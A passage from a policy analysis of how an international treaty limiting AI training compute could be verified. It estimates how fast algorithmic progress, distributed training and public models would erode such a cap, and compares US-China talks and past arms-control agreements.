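One of the targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. On sixteen chips, a 10% error over a month is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, an amount the draft treaty would let anyone use without permission. On 100,000 chips, it is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the treaty's cap. Lucid Computing says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its own system is not good enough for a treaty.

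According to Lucid's summary of Amodo's progress review of the field, methods for re-execution have advanced well, but work on securing the machines that would do it, installing the taps and physically protecting the sites is behind schedule. Nobody has started testing a re-execution system by attacking it. Verification of training is further behind than verification of inference. Peigné and colleagues say that no technical means of verifying training exists, so regulators who set thresholds for training compute still rely on what companies tell them.

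### The Institute for Progress's programme

The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes six proposals for how the US government could speed this work up. The main one is an AI Verification Consortium of companies, philanthropists and government, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. No organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready if governments suddenly want them. The consortium would decide what the tools should be able to verify and by when, and give grants to meet those goals. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP thinks leading companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes charge.

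The consortium would next get researchers hardware to experiment on and break. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, while an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP hopes AI companies and cloud providers will donate much of this hardware.

It also proposes two kinds of prize. Small prizes would go to whoever solves a well-defined problem, such as using power consumption to tell training from inference. A larger contest would give each team a working cluster of less than a megawatt and have the teams sign mock agreements about how the clusters would be used. Teams would then win money for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would address the gap in adversarial testing. In *AI #189*, Zvi mentions a related prize that the philanthropic funder SFF has already put up, worth $5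 million to $20 million, for helping AI companies inspect each other.

The fourth proposal is a complete verifiable data centre, which IFP expects to take several pilot projects. American intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade its checks. The fifth is for the defence research agency DARPA to fund working prototypes and for the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. DARPA's predecessor ran a similar programme, Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet violations of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

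The last proposal is for intelligence agencies to learn, without the other side's help, where foreign chips are and what they are being used for. IFP points out that this would matter most if governments struck a deal before the other tools were ready.

IFP gives no dates or overall budget for these six proposals. It argues that they are worth doing even if the dangers turn out to be small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues are still unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, but they say their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation now.

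### Crude now or precise later

A crude regime wastes a lot of hardware. At $30,000 each, the world's 20 million frontier chips would be worth about $600 billion. If they last five years, idling them all for a month wastes about $10 billion, not counting the services that people lose. Many chips are older and cheaper, but even a tenth of that $10 billion would pay for dozens of the clusters that IFP wants. Preparation that shortens a shutdown by even one month would therefore save far more than it is likely to cost.

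Crude checks can also reveal more secrets than sophisticated ones. Inspecting an empty, silent building reveals little beyond its size and location. But once the chips are running, inspectors without taps or sealed machines have to read logs and question engineers, and they may learn trade secrets in the process. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate over inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year excluded underground tests. An AI agreement that covered only what today's tools can verify might leave out inference in the same way.

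Waiting for precise tools has a different risk, which is that AI research could be automated before they are ready. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple model by the research organisation METR puts 99% automation at 2032. If the company leaders are right, new chips would arrive too late. Even Lucid's test would not finish until mid-2028 if it began at the end of 2026, and somebody would then have to scale the system up. If METR's forecast is right, there would be time for taps and perhaps for a first generation of new chips.

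Given that uncertainty, governments that wanted to stop such research would do better to start with crude checks and relax them later than to wait. The main objection is that no government would sign such an expensive treaty. If so, work on better tools matters even more, because they would make a treaty cheaper and so easier to sign.

### A staged start

Some existing proposals already contain a sequence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Only "eventually" would the chips carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them. A fuller sequence, based on the readiness of each tool, might run as follows:

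1. Before any agreement, companies publish audited accounts of their computing, intelligence agencies look for the other side's chips, and engineers attack prototypes in shared testbeds.
2. When the agreement takes effect, each side declares its large sites and switches off those that do frontier training. Inspectors count the chips and stay. Sites that serve customers keep running if inspectors have replaced the fast connections between groups of chips with slow ones.
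3. Sites get their fast connections back as they receive taps and sealed machines, starting with those that only do inference.
4. Permitted training resumes at sites where re-execution has worked for training too.
5. New chips with secure controls replace the old ones, and the parties withdraw some of the inspectors.

The accuracy of the equipment would determine how large a site could safely restart. If the verifier can account for a site's computing to within 10%, a site with about 3,900 H100s could operate for a month before the unexplained computing was enough for a run that broke the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. With an error of 1%, the site could have 39,000. These figures assume that sites cannot pool their work, and that inspectors wipe the machines each month so that nobody can carry a hidden run forward. Amodo's test suggests that the wiping is not yet good enough.

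Owners losing billions of dollars would press for each stage to end early, so the parties should agree on the conditions for ending each one before they sign. They might require a device to withstand attacks by both governments' engineers for a set number of months and to keep false alarms below an agreed rate. They would also need to agree that if somebody found a way to defeat the taps, the affected sites would return to slow connections or switch off until engineers had fixed the fault, which is how the draft treaty already treats chips that inspectors cannot check.

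## How long before technical progress wears it out?

A limit set in FLOP protects less each year, even if the verification equipment works perfectly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Cheaper chips, and chips that escape monitoring, let a violator do more operations. New training methods may let many small sites do the work of one large one. Some models' weights are already public, so a violator can improve one of those models instead of training one from scratch.

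In Scher and Thiergart's example, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### A basic estimate

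Suppose a forbidden capability needs D FLOP today, and a violator could secretly use h FLOP on a training run. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years it is D/aᵗ. The limit fails when this equals h, which happens after

t = ln(D/h) / ln(a) years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, lets anyone keep a cluster of 16 H100s without registering it. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If the forbidden capability needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner would be short by a factor of 1,000. If technical progress reduced that shortfall by a factor of 3 each year, it would disappear after ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years. The table gives the number of years for other shortfalls and rates.

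| D/h | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

These are the dates when a violator could start a successful run, assuming nobody found the chips first. Because the formula uses the logarithm of D/h, even a large error in the verifier's estimate of hidden chips changes the dates fairly little. If h is ten times larger than expected, the limit fails 2.1 years sooner at 3× a year and about seven months sooner at 60×. But a very large hidden stock would still make the limit fail quickly. In this example, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s would already have more than half the compute it needed, and progress at 3× a year would close the gap in about five months.

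### Where the rates come from

The 3× rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The rate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, cites two other estimates close to this rate, a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei and a figure of about 3× based on the falling prices of openly available models.

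The 6× rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale of capability. As a check, the paper looks for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Such comparisons can be badly wrong over short periods. If a model uses a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, naively compounding that gain over 12 months gives a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million times a year.

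The 16× and 60× rates come from the same data and differ only in how the results were averaged. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median line fell by 16× a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by judgement, fell by 60×.

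Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. The faster estimates cover more recent years and include post-training. They may also be too high if developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the estimates falsely assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Its author, Anson Ho, reports a criticism that this assumption could have made one of his own estimates up to nine times too fast. Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI expects 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. With a shortfall of 1,000×, the regime would last three years at Ho's best guess and between 1.8 and 10 years across his interval.

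Which rate applies also depends on what the regime forbids. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A violator trying to reproduce something existing models can do could distill those models, so the fast rates may be realistic. If the regime stopped everyone before they reached the forbidden capability, there would be no model with that capability to distill, and a slower rate seems more plausible. Distillation may not explain the whole gap between the fast and slow rates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

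### Lowering the limit each year

The parties could lower the cap as methods improved, but to keep forbidding the same capability they would have to divide it each year by *a*, the factor by which methods improve annually. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²², the level below which developers need no permission today, after 4.2 years if methods improved 3× a year, or after 20 months at 16×. By then the cap would prohibit a good deal of ordinary research.

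A lower cap does nothing about a cluster that inspectors don't know about. To stop a hidden violator, the regime also has to reduce h, which means registering ever smaller clusters. According to Scher and colleagues, if progress is 3× a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring also shrinks threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years, or in one year at 16×. Eventually the regime would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

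If inspectors could reduce h, the amount a violator has, by a factor of b each year, ln(a) in the formula would become ln(a/b). Halving h every year would extend the 6.3-year lifetime at 3× to 17 years, but the 2.5-year lifetime at 16× only to 3.3. Tightening the rules therefore helps much more when progress is slow. As an early step to make tightening easier, Barnett suggests that governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres instead.

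### More chips and smaller sites

The formula so far assumes that h stays the same, but a violator could replace old chips with better ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If h grew at that rate, the lifetime would fall from 6.3 years to 5.1 years.

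The limit would fail much sooner if factories kept expanding and a fixed share of their output went missing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months. If a hidden stock grew that fast, h would quadruple each year and the limit would fail after 2.8 years.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this growth to show a different way that an agreement could wear out. In the model, two countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after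 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These figures come from an invented scenario with assumed payoffs and are not a forecast. But the model gives a reason to limit chip production as well as chip use, because the catch-up time shrinks only while the stock of chips is growing.

Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, could increase h without any new chips. Newer methods let groups of chips work independently for longer before they exchange updates to the model's weights, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing improvements to these methods.

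Suppose a violator bought a hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape registration under the draft treaty. The chips would cost $48 million at $30,000 each. If the clusters worked together at half the efficiency of a single site, they could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a year. The shortfall in the earlier example would drop from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 20, and the limit would last 2.7 years if technical progress ran at 3× a year, or 13 months at 16×.

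Barnett lists several responses. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between sites, although a skilled violator might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for the operation directly. Regulators could also limit the memory of unregistered clusters, which looks more promising. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, but a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes even before training adds working data. The violator would have to train a smaller model or split each copy between sites, which requires much more communication. A rule that counts only operations would not preserve this obstacle for long, because Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has roughly 75% more memory.

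### Models that are already public

A violator who starts with a public model has less work to do. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. Anyone can therefore store them on an ordinary drive. No one knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone.

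In the formula, D becomes the compute needed to get from the public model to the forbidden capability. If this were 1% of the compute needed to start from scratch, a shortfall of 1,000 would become 10, and the lifetime at 3× a year would fall from 6.3 years to 2.1. The 1% is invented, but large improvements have come from little compute before. One estimate is that teaching models to reason step by step improved them as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have, though they then need more compute for each answer. Barnett (2025) notes that post-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training. Someone who discovered another such method under a treaty could apply it to any capable model that people had downloaded before the treaty began.

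The draft treaty's lower cap on further training, 10²³ FLOP, would not prevent this, because an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could exceed it in six months. A ban on releasing new models would at least keep the violator's starting point from improving. But if a public model were already dangerous, the ban would come too late, because a small cluster could very likely run that model and no limit on training would prevent it.

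### Would research continue at the old pace?

Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a cap on compute might also slow the technical progress that makes the cap less effective. Barnett tested this in 2025 by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper used and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the experiments would have been possible under various caps.

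Even a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers ran each model on a single machine whose eight chips were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could repeat the experiments in under two hours.

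Barnett acknowledges that published papers leave out failed experiments and often leave out later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than the papers report. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5× a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have more reason to avoid waste. A bigger limitation is that the study counts innovations without weighting them by how much compute they save, so half of the innovations might account for far less than half of the progress.

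In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more or less compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023.

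Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they could explain. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

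*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea as a formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T rises too. Under this formula, a violator with a small cluster would gain nothing from algorithms that work only on a large one.

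Some independent evidence supports this. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a small model 3.5-fold, while the largest advances in the literature saved 10- to 50-fold or more, but only at large scale. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it. The claim that discovering the largest advances also requires large computers is harder to accept, because the Transformer's inventors used so little computing.

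The argument from scale has several weaknesses. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments and did not test the effects of better data or post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible, although it relied on past models rather than controlled experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale because they were building ever larger models. Under a cap, they would have more reason to look for ones that work at small scale.

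A likely violator would also have enough compute to use all the scale-dependent gains that the Gundlach study describes. The study's 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do about 15 times that in a year. The need for scale would therefore protect the regime only against future methods that require even more compute.

If those methods do need it, a violator's progress could be quite slow. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve by only about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same. At that rate, a 1,000-fold shortfall would last almost 15 years. But the estimate leaves out better data, which a violator could also use, so it is best treated as an optimistic case.

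### AI researchers on permitted chips

Under an inference-only rule, existing models could still do AI research. If they sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of s, the regime's lifetime would be divided by s, because a would become aˢ and ln(aˢ) = s × ln(a). Doubling the pace would cut the lifetime from 6.3 years to 3.1, and a tenfold increase would cut it to less than eight months.

A state could run the AI researchers at a declared site and carry the resulting code to the hidden chips, so the hidden cluster would not have to do this research. The state could also use permitted models to write training data. Epoch AI thinks better data, some of it generated by models, may explain most of the recent progress in AI software.

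Researchers disagree about how much faster the research would go. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems doing the research could keep accelerating progress even as new ideas become harder to find. This depends on whether doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If it does, each round of improvements provides enough extra AI researchers to make the next round faster. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Correcting them for faster recent progress makes this acceleration look more likely, while allowing for gains that depend on scale makes it look less likely.

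A compute regime would slow some of this research by preventing large experiments. But AI researchers limited to small experiments would probably concentrate on methods that work at small scale, which are the most useful to someone with a hidden cluster. The shortage of chips would therefore slow a company at the frontier more than it would slow the research that undermines the regime.

### What restrictions on research could achieve

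Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Restrictions that halved the pace of technical progress would double the regime's lifetime. For example, if progress would otherwise be 10× a year and the shortfall is 1,000×, the lifetime would rise from three years to six.

Restrictions would work best on large organisations and on publication. A company could not easily hide thousands of staff doing forbidden work, and Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors could also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which Scher and colleagues would treat as evidence of banned research. If less research were published, violators would have to make more discoveries themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues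 that developers with little compute could fall behind if leading companies kept their methods secret, but would still catch up eventually as long as some progress was shared.

This conflicts with proposals to make research transparent, such as Plan A, under which the United States and China would see each other's research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A's supporters say a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That may be true, but a covert project that lagged behind would still be dangerous once it reached the forbidden capability, and published research would help it get there.

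Restricting research is also a poor substitute for limiting compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective. Developers could keep getting more out of existing methods by training larger models.

Even a well-enforced ban could not erase methods people already know, and a single discovery it failed to prevent could undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years of progress at the 3× rate. They warn that another such jump could come with little notice. Researchers could also move to countries outside the agreement, and states might refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories. Restrictions on people would slow progress much less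 once AI systems could do the research.

A ban on better algorithms would also fail to cover much of the work on data. Companies clean, select and generate data for many harmless purposes, and inspectors would struggle to tell which data could improve a forbidden model.

### From months to more than a decade

A regime's technical lifetime could be anywhere from a few months to about 15 years, depending on the assumptions. The scenarios below combine the published rates with the illustrative shortfalls used above.

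| Assumptions | Yearly progress | D/h | Technical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violator gains little from better data or large-scale methods | 1.6× | 1,000 | 15 years |
| The 2012–2023 rate continues | 3× | 1,000 | 6.3 years |
| Ho's best guess, with restrictions that halve the pace | 3.2× | 1,000 | 6 years |
| Ho's best guess, without restrictions | 10× | 1,000 | 3 years |
| The 2012–2023 rate, with a hundred small clusters training together | 3× | 20 | 2.7 years |
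| Ho's best guess, with a hundred small clusters training together | 10× | 20 | 1.3 years |
| The same, with AI researchers doubling the pace | 100× | 20 | 8 months |

Three years is a reasonable planning estimate if the parties find nearly all the chips but do not restrict research. Six years would probably require effective restrictions on research or a return to the slower progress of the past. A regime that allowed unlimited inference by models capable of AI research might not last a year, even if it counted chips accurately.

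All these lifetimes depend on D, the least certain number of all. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they set their cap low. If the true figure were only ten times what a violator could already use, the limit would fail within a year at Ho's rate. Barnett warns that governments may learn where the threshold was only after somebody has crossed it.

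## Would governments join, and would they stay in?

A regime's technical lifetime matters only if governments sign the agreement and keep to it. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to any verification. Neither has accepted a limit on compute or offered to let the other inspect a data centre.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China agreed to start the current round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the two leaders' consensus on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026).

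Trump was less keen. On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

It did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. He thought the channel could survive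 periods of tension if the two sides protected sensitive information well. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", using his preferred term for AI, short for "superintelligence" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). No written statement records the presidents' understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that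 China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. TechRadar notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

A day later, in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told NBC that the leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

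The United States was tightening its chip controls in the same week, partly through the new rule on rented computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none.

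Beijing's public statements are friendlier to cooperation, but they are just as vague and would fit almost any policy, including a verification regime. In September Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). In November the state news agency reported that he had urged Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

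The two men are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Within eight weeks, Trump went from wanting no change to promising joint guardrails. A strict treaty still looks a long way off, but his position has been too unstable for a confident forecast either way.

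### What keeps a party in

A government will stay in a compute agreement as long as it expects to gain more from restraint than from cheating or leaving. Mutual restraint may be worth different amounts to the United States and China. The United States would give up the chance to widen its lead, while China would accept second place for the length of the agreement but would stop falling further behind.

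In the earlier example, a state that valued racing alone at 10 and mutual restraint at 3 was deterred if its chance of being caught exceeded 78%, provided the response always came in time. If inspectors detect cheating with probability d, and the response then arrives in time with probability r, d × r must exceed 78%. Inspectors who caught 99% of violations would still not deter the state if only half of the responses came in time, because d × r would be about 50%.

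A heavier penalty lowers the chance of a timely response, p, needed to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a state that was caught ended up with a payoff of 1, the value of a mutual race. If sanctions and lost trade reduced this to −5, cheating would be worth 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 10 − 15p. Restraint would be the better choice if p exceeded 47%, so the same inspectors would be just good enough. The threshold would be higher for a government that doubted its rivals would impose the sanctions.

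### Two weeks to break out

How often a response can arrive in time depends on breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach a forbidden capability after leaving or openly breaking the agreement. Suppose a state has one million declared H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation they perform

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second,

so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. The state would not have to hide anything. It could expel the inspectors, and they would know at once that it had broken the agreement, but it would have its model before most governments had agreed on a reply. It would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes.

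The run may take longer than two weeks, because chips scattered over many sites would work less efficiently together and a run of this size might fail the first time. But engineers could prepare the code and data before their government left, and better methods would shorten the run. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same chips would need less than two days. Today, a state that started from a public model and had only 1% of the training left to do could finish in three and a half hours.

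The quickest response would be for the other side to start training too. If it also had a million chips and began three days later, it would finish three days behind. With only 200,000 chips, it would need 72 days and would finish about two months behind. The ability to match a violator therefore protects the side with more chips, and it might discourage the weaker side from leaving the agreement. But once both sides are training, the agreement has failed, and each will soon have a forbidden model.

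Breakout takes longer if the declared chips are hard to seize or to use for training. It would take a year only if the state could use no more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of its million.

| Arrangement | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A million connected chips in one country | 2 weeks | Few responses would work in time |
| Slow cables between groups of chips, with the fast switches stored abroad | 2 weeks, plus the time to get and fit new switches | The state could stockpile switches |
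| Chips that stop unless both parties keep renewing permission | 2 weeks, plus the time to break the locks | Existing chips have no such locks |
| 90% of the chips in neutral countries | 5 months | A host might side with the violator or take the chips itself |
| At most 40,000 H100-equivalents per country | 1 year | The country loses most of its AI services |

Removing the switches could begin soonest, because it needs no new chips. A million chips need about 36,000 large switches at the ratio in the reference design that Teague and colleagues describe, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice an order of that size. A state could still buy them slowly over several years. The locks could add more time, but neither side is likely to accept them for all its chips, because of the risk of a wartime shutdown.

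Dispersing chips works only if the hosts are neutral. If the United States and China held each other's chips, a violator could seize the other country's chips along with any of its own still at home. Dispersal also conflicts with current American policy, since Trump announced on 20 November that he would penalise companies that tried to build data centres outside the United States.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for lengthening a country's breakout time, in that case the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage monitored by inspectors and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia. The Obama administration estimated that this lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to a year. Governments could store chips in the same way, but this wouldn't work for trained models because a state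 could keep a copy.

### How long earlier agreements lasted

The record of arms control shows how long states will tolerate limits and inspections, and why they stop.

| Agreement | In force | Verification | What preserved or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to the present | International inspections | Most members do not want bombs, and they strengthened the inspections after Iraq cheated |
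| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 to the present | None | Members could stay in and cheat |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | Inspections until 2001 | An unresolved charge of cheating, and China's missiles |
| New START on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Inspections until 2020 | War in Ukraine, then a fixed end date |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 for the United States | International inspections | A change of American president |

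Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site worked on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors discovered the full programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to search almost anywhere. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare far more and to admit inspectors to more places. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived this serious failure because its members still wanted what it offered and were willing to strengthen its inspections.

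Inspectors found signs of cheating in North Korea, but enforcement failed. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused to let them see two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme for about eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty on one day's notice, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

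The INF Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. When the United States declared in 2014 that Russia had tested a new missile at a forbidden range, the treaty therefore no longer provided a routine way to examine it. Russia denied the accusation for five years. In 2019 the United States gave six months' notice and left. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building the same class of missiles without limit.

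New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

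The Biological Weapons Convention is older than any of these except the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its age is poor evidence that members complied. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the truth in 1992. States spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets. Negotiators of a compute treaty are likely to hear both arguments.

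New START lasted 15 years and the INF Treaty 31, while a compute regime might remain technically effective for only three to six. It would therefore not need to last unusually long for an arms agreement. But a state that left a missile treaty needed years to build a new arsenal, so its rivals had time to react. If a state left a compute agreement, the other parties might have only days to respond.

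### Which nuclear tools would transfer to AI

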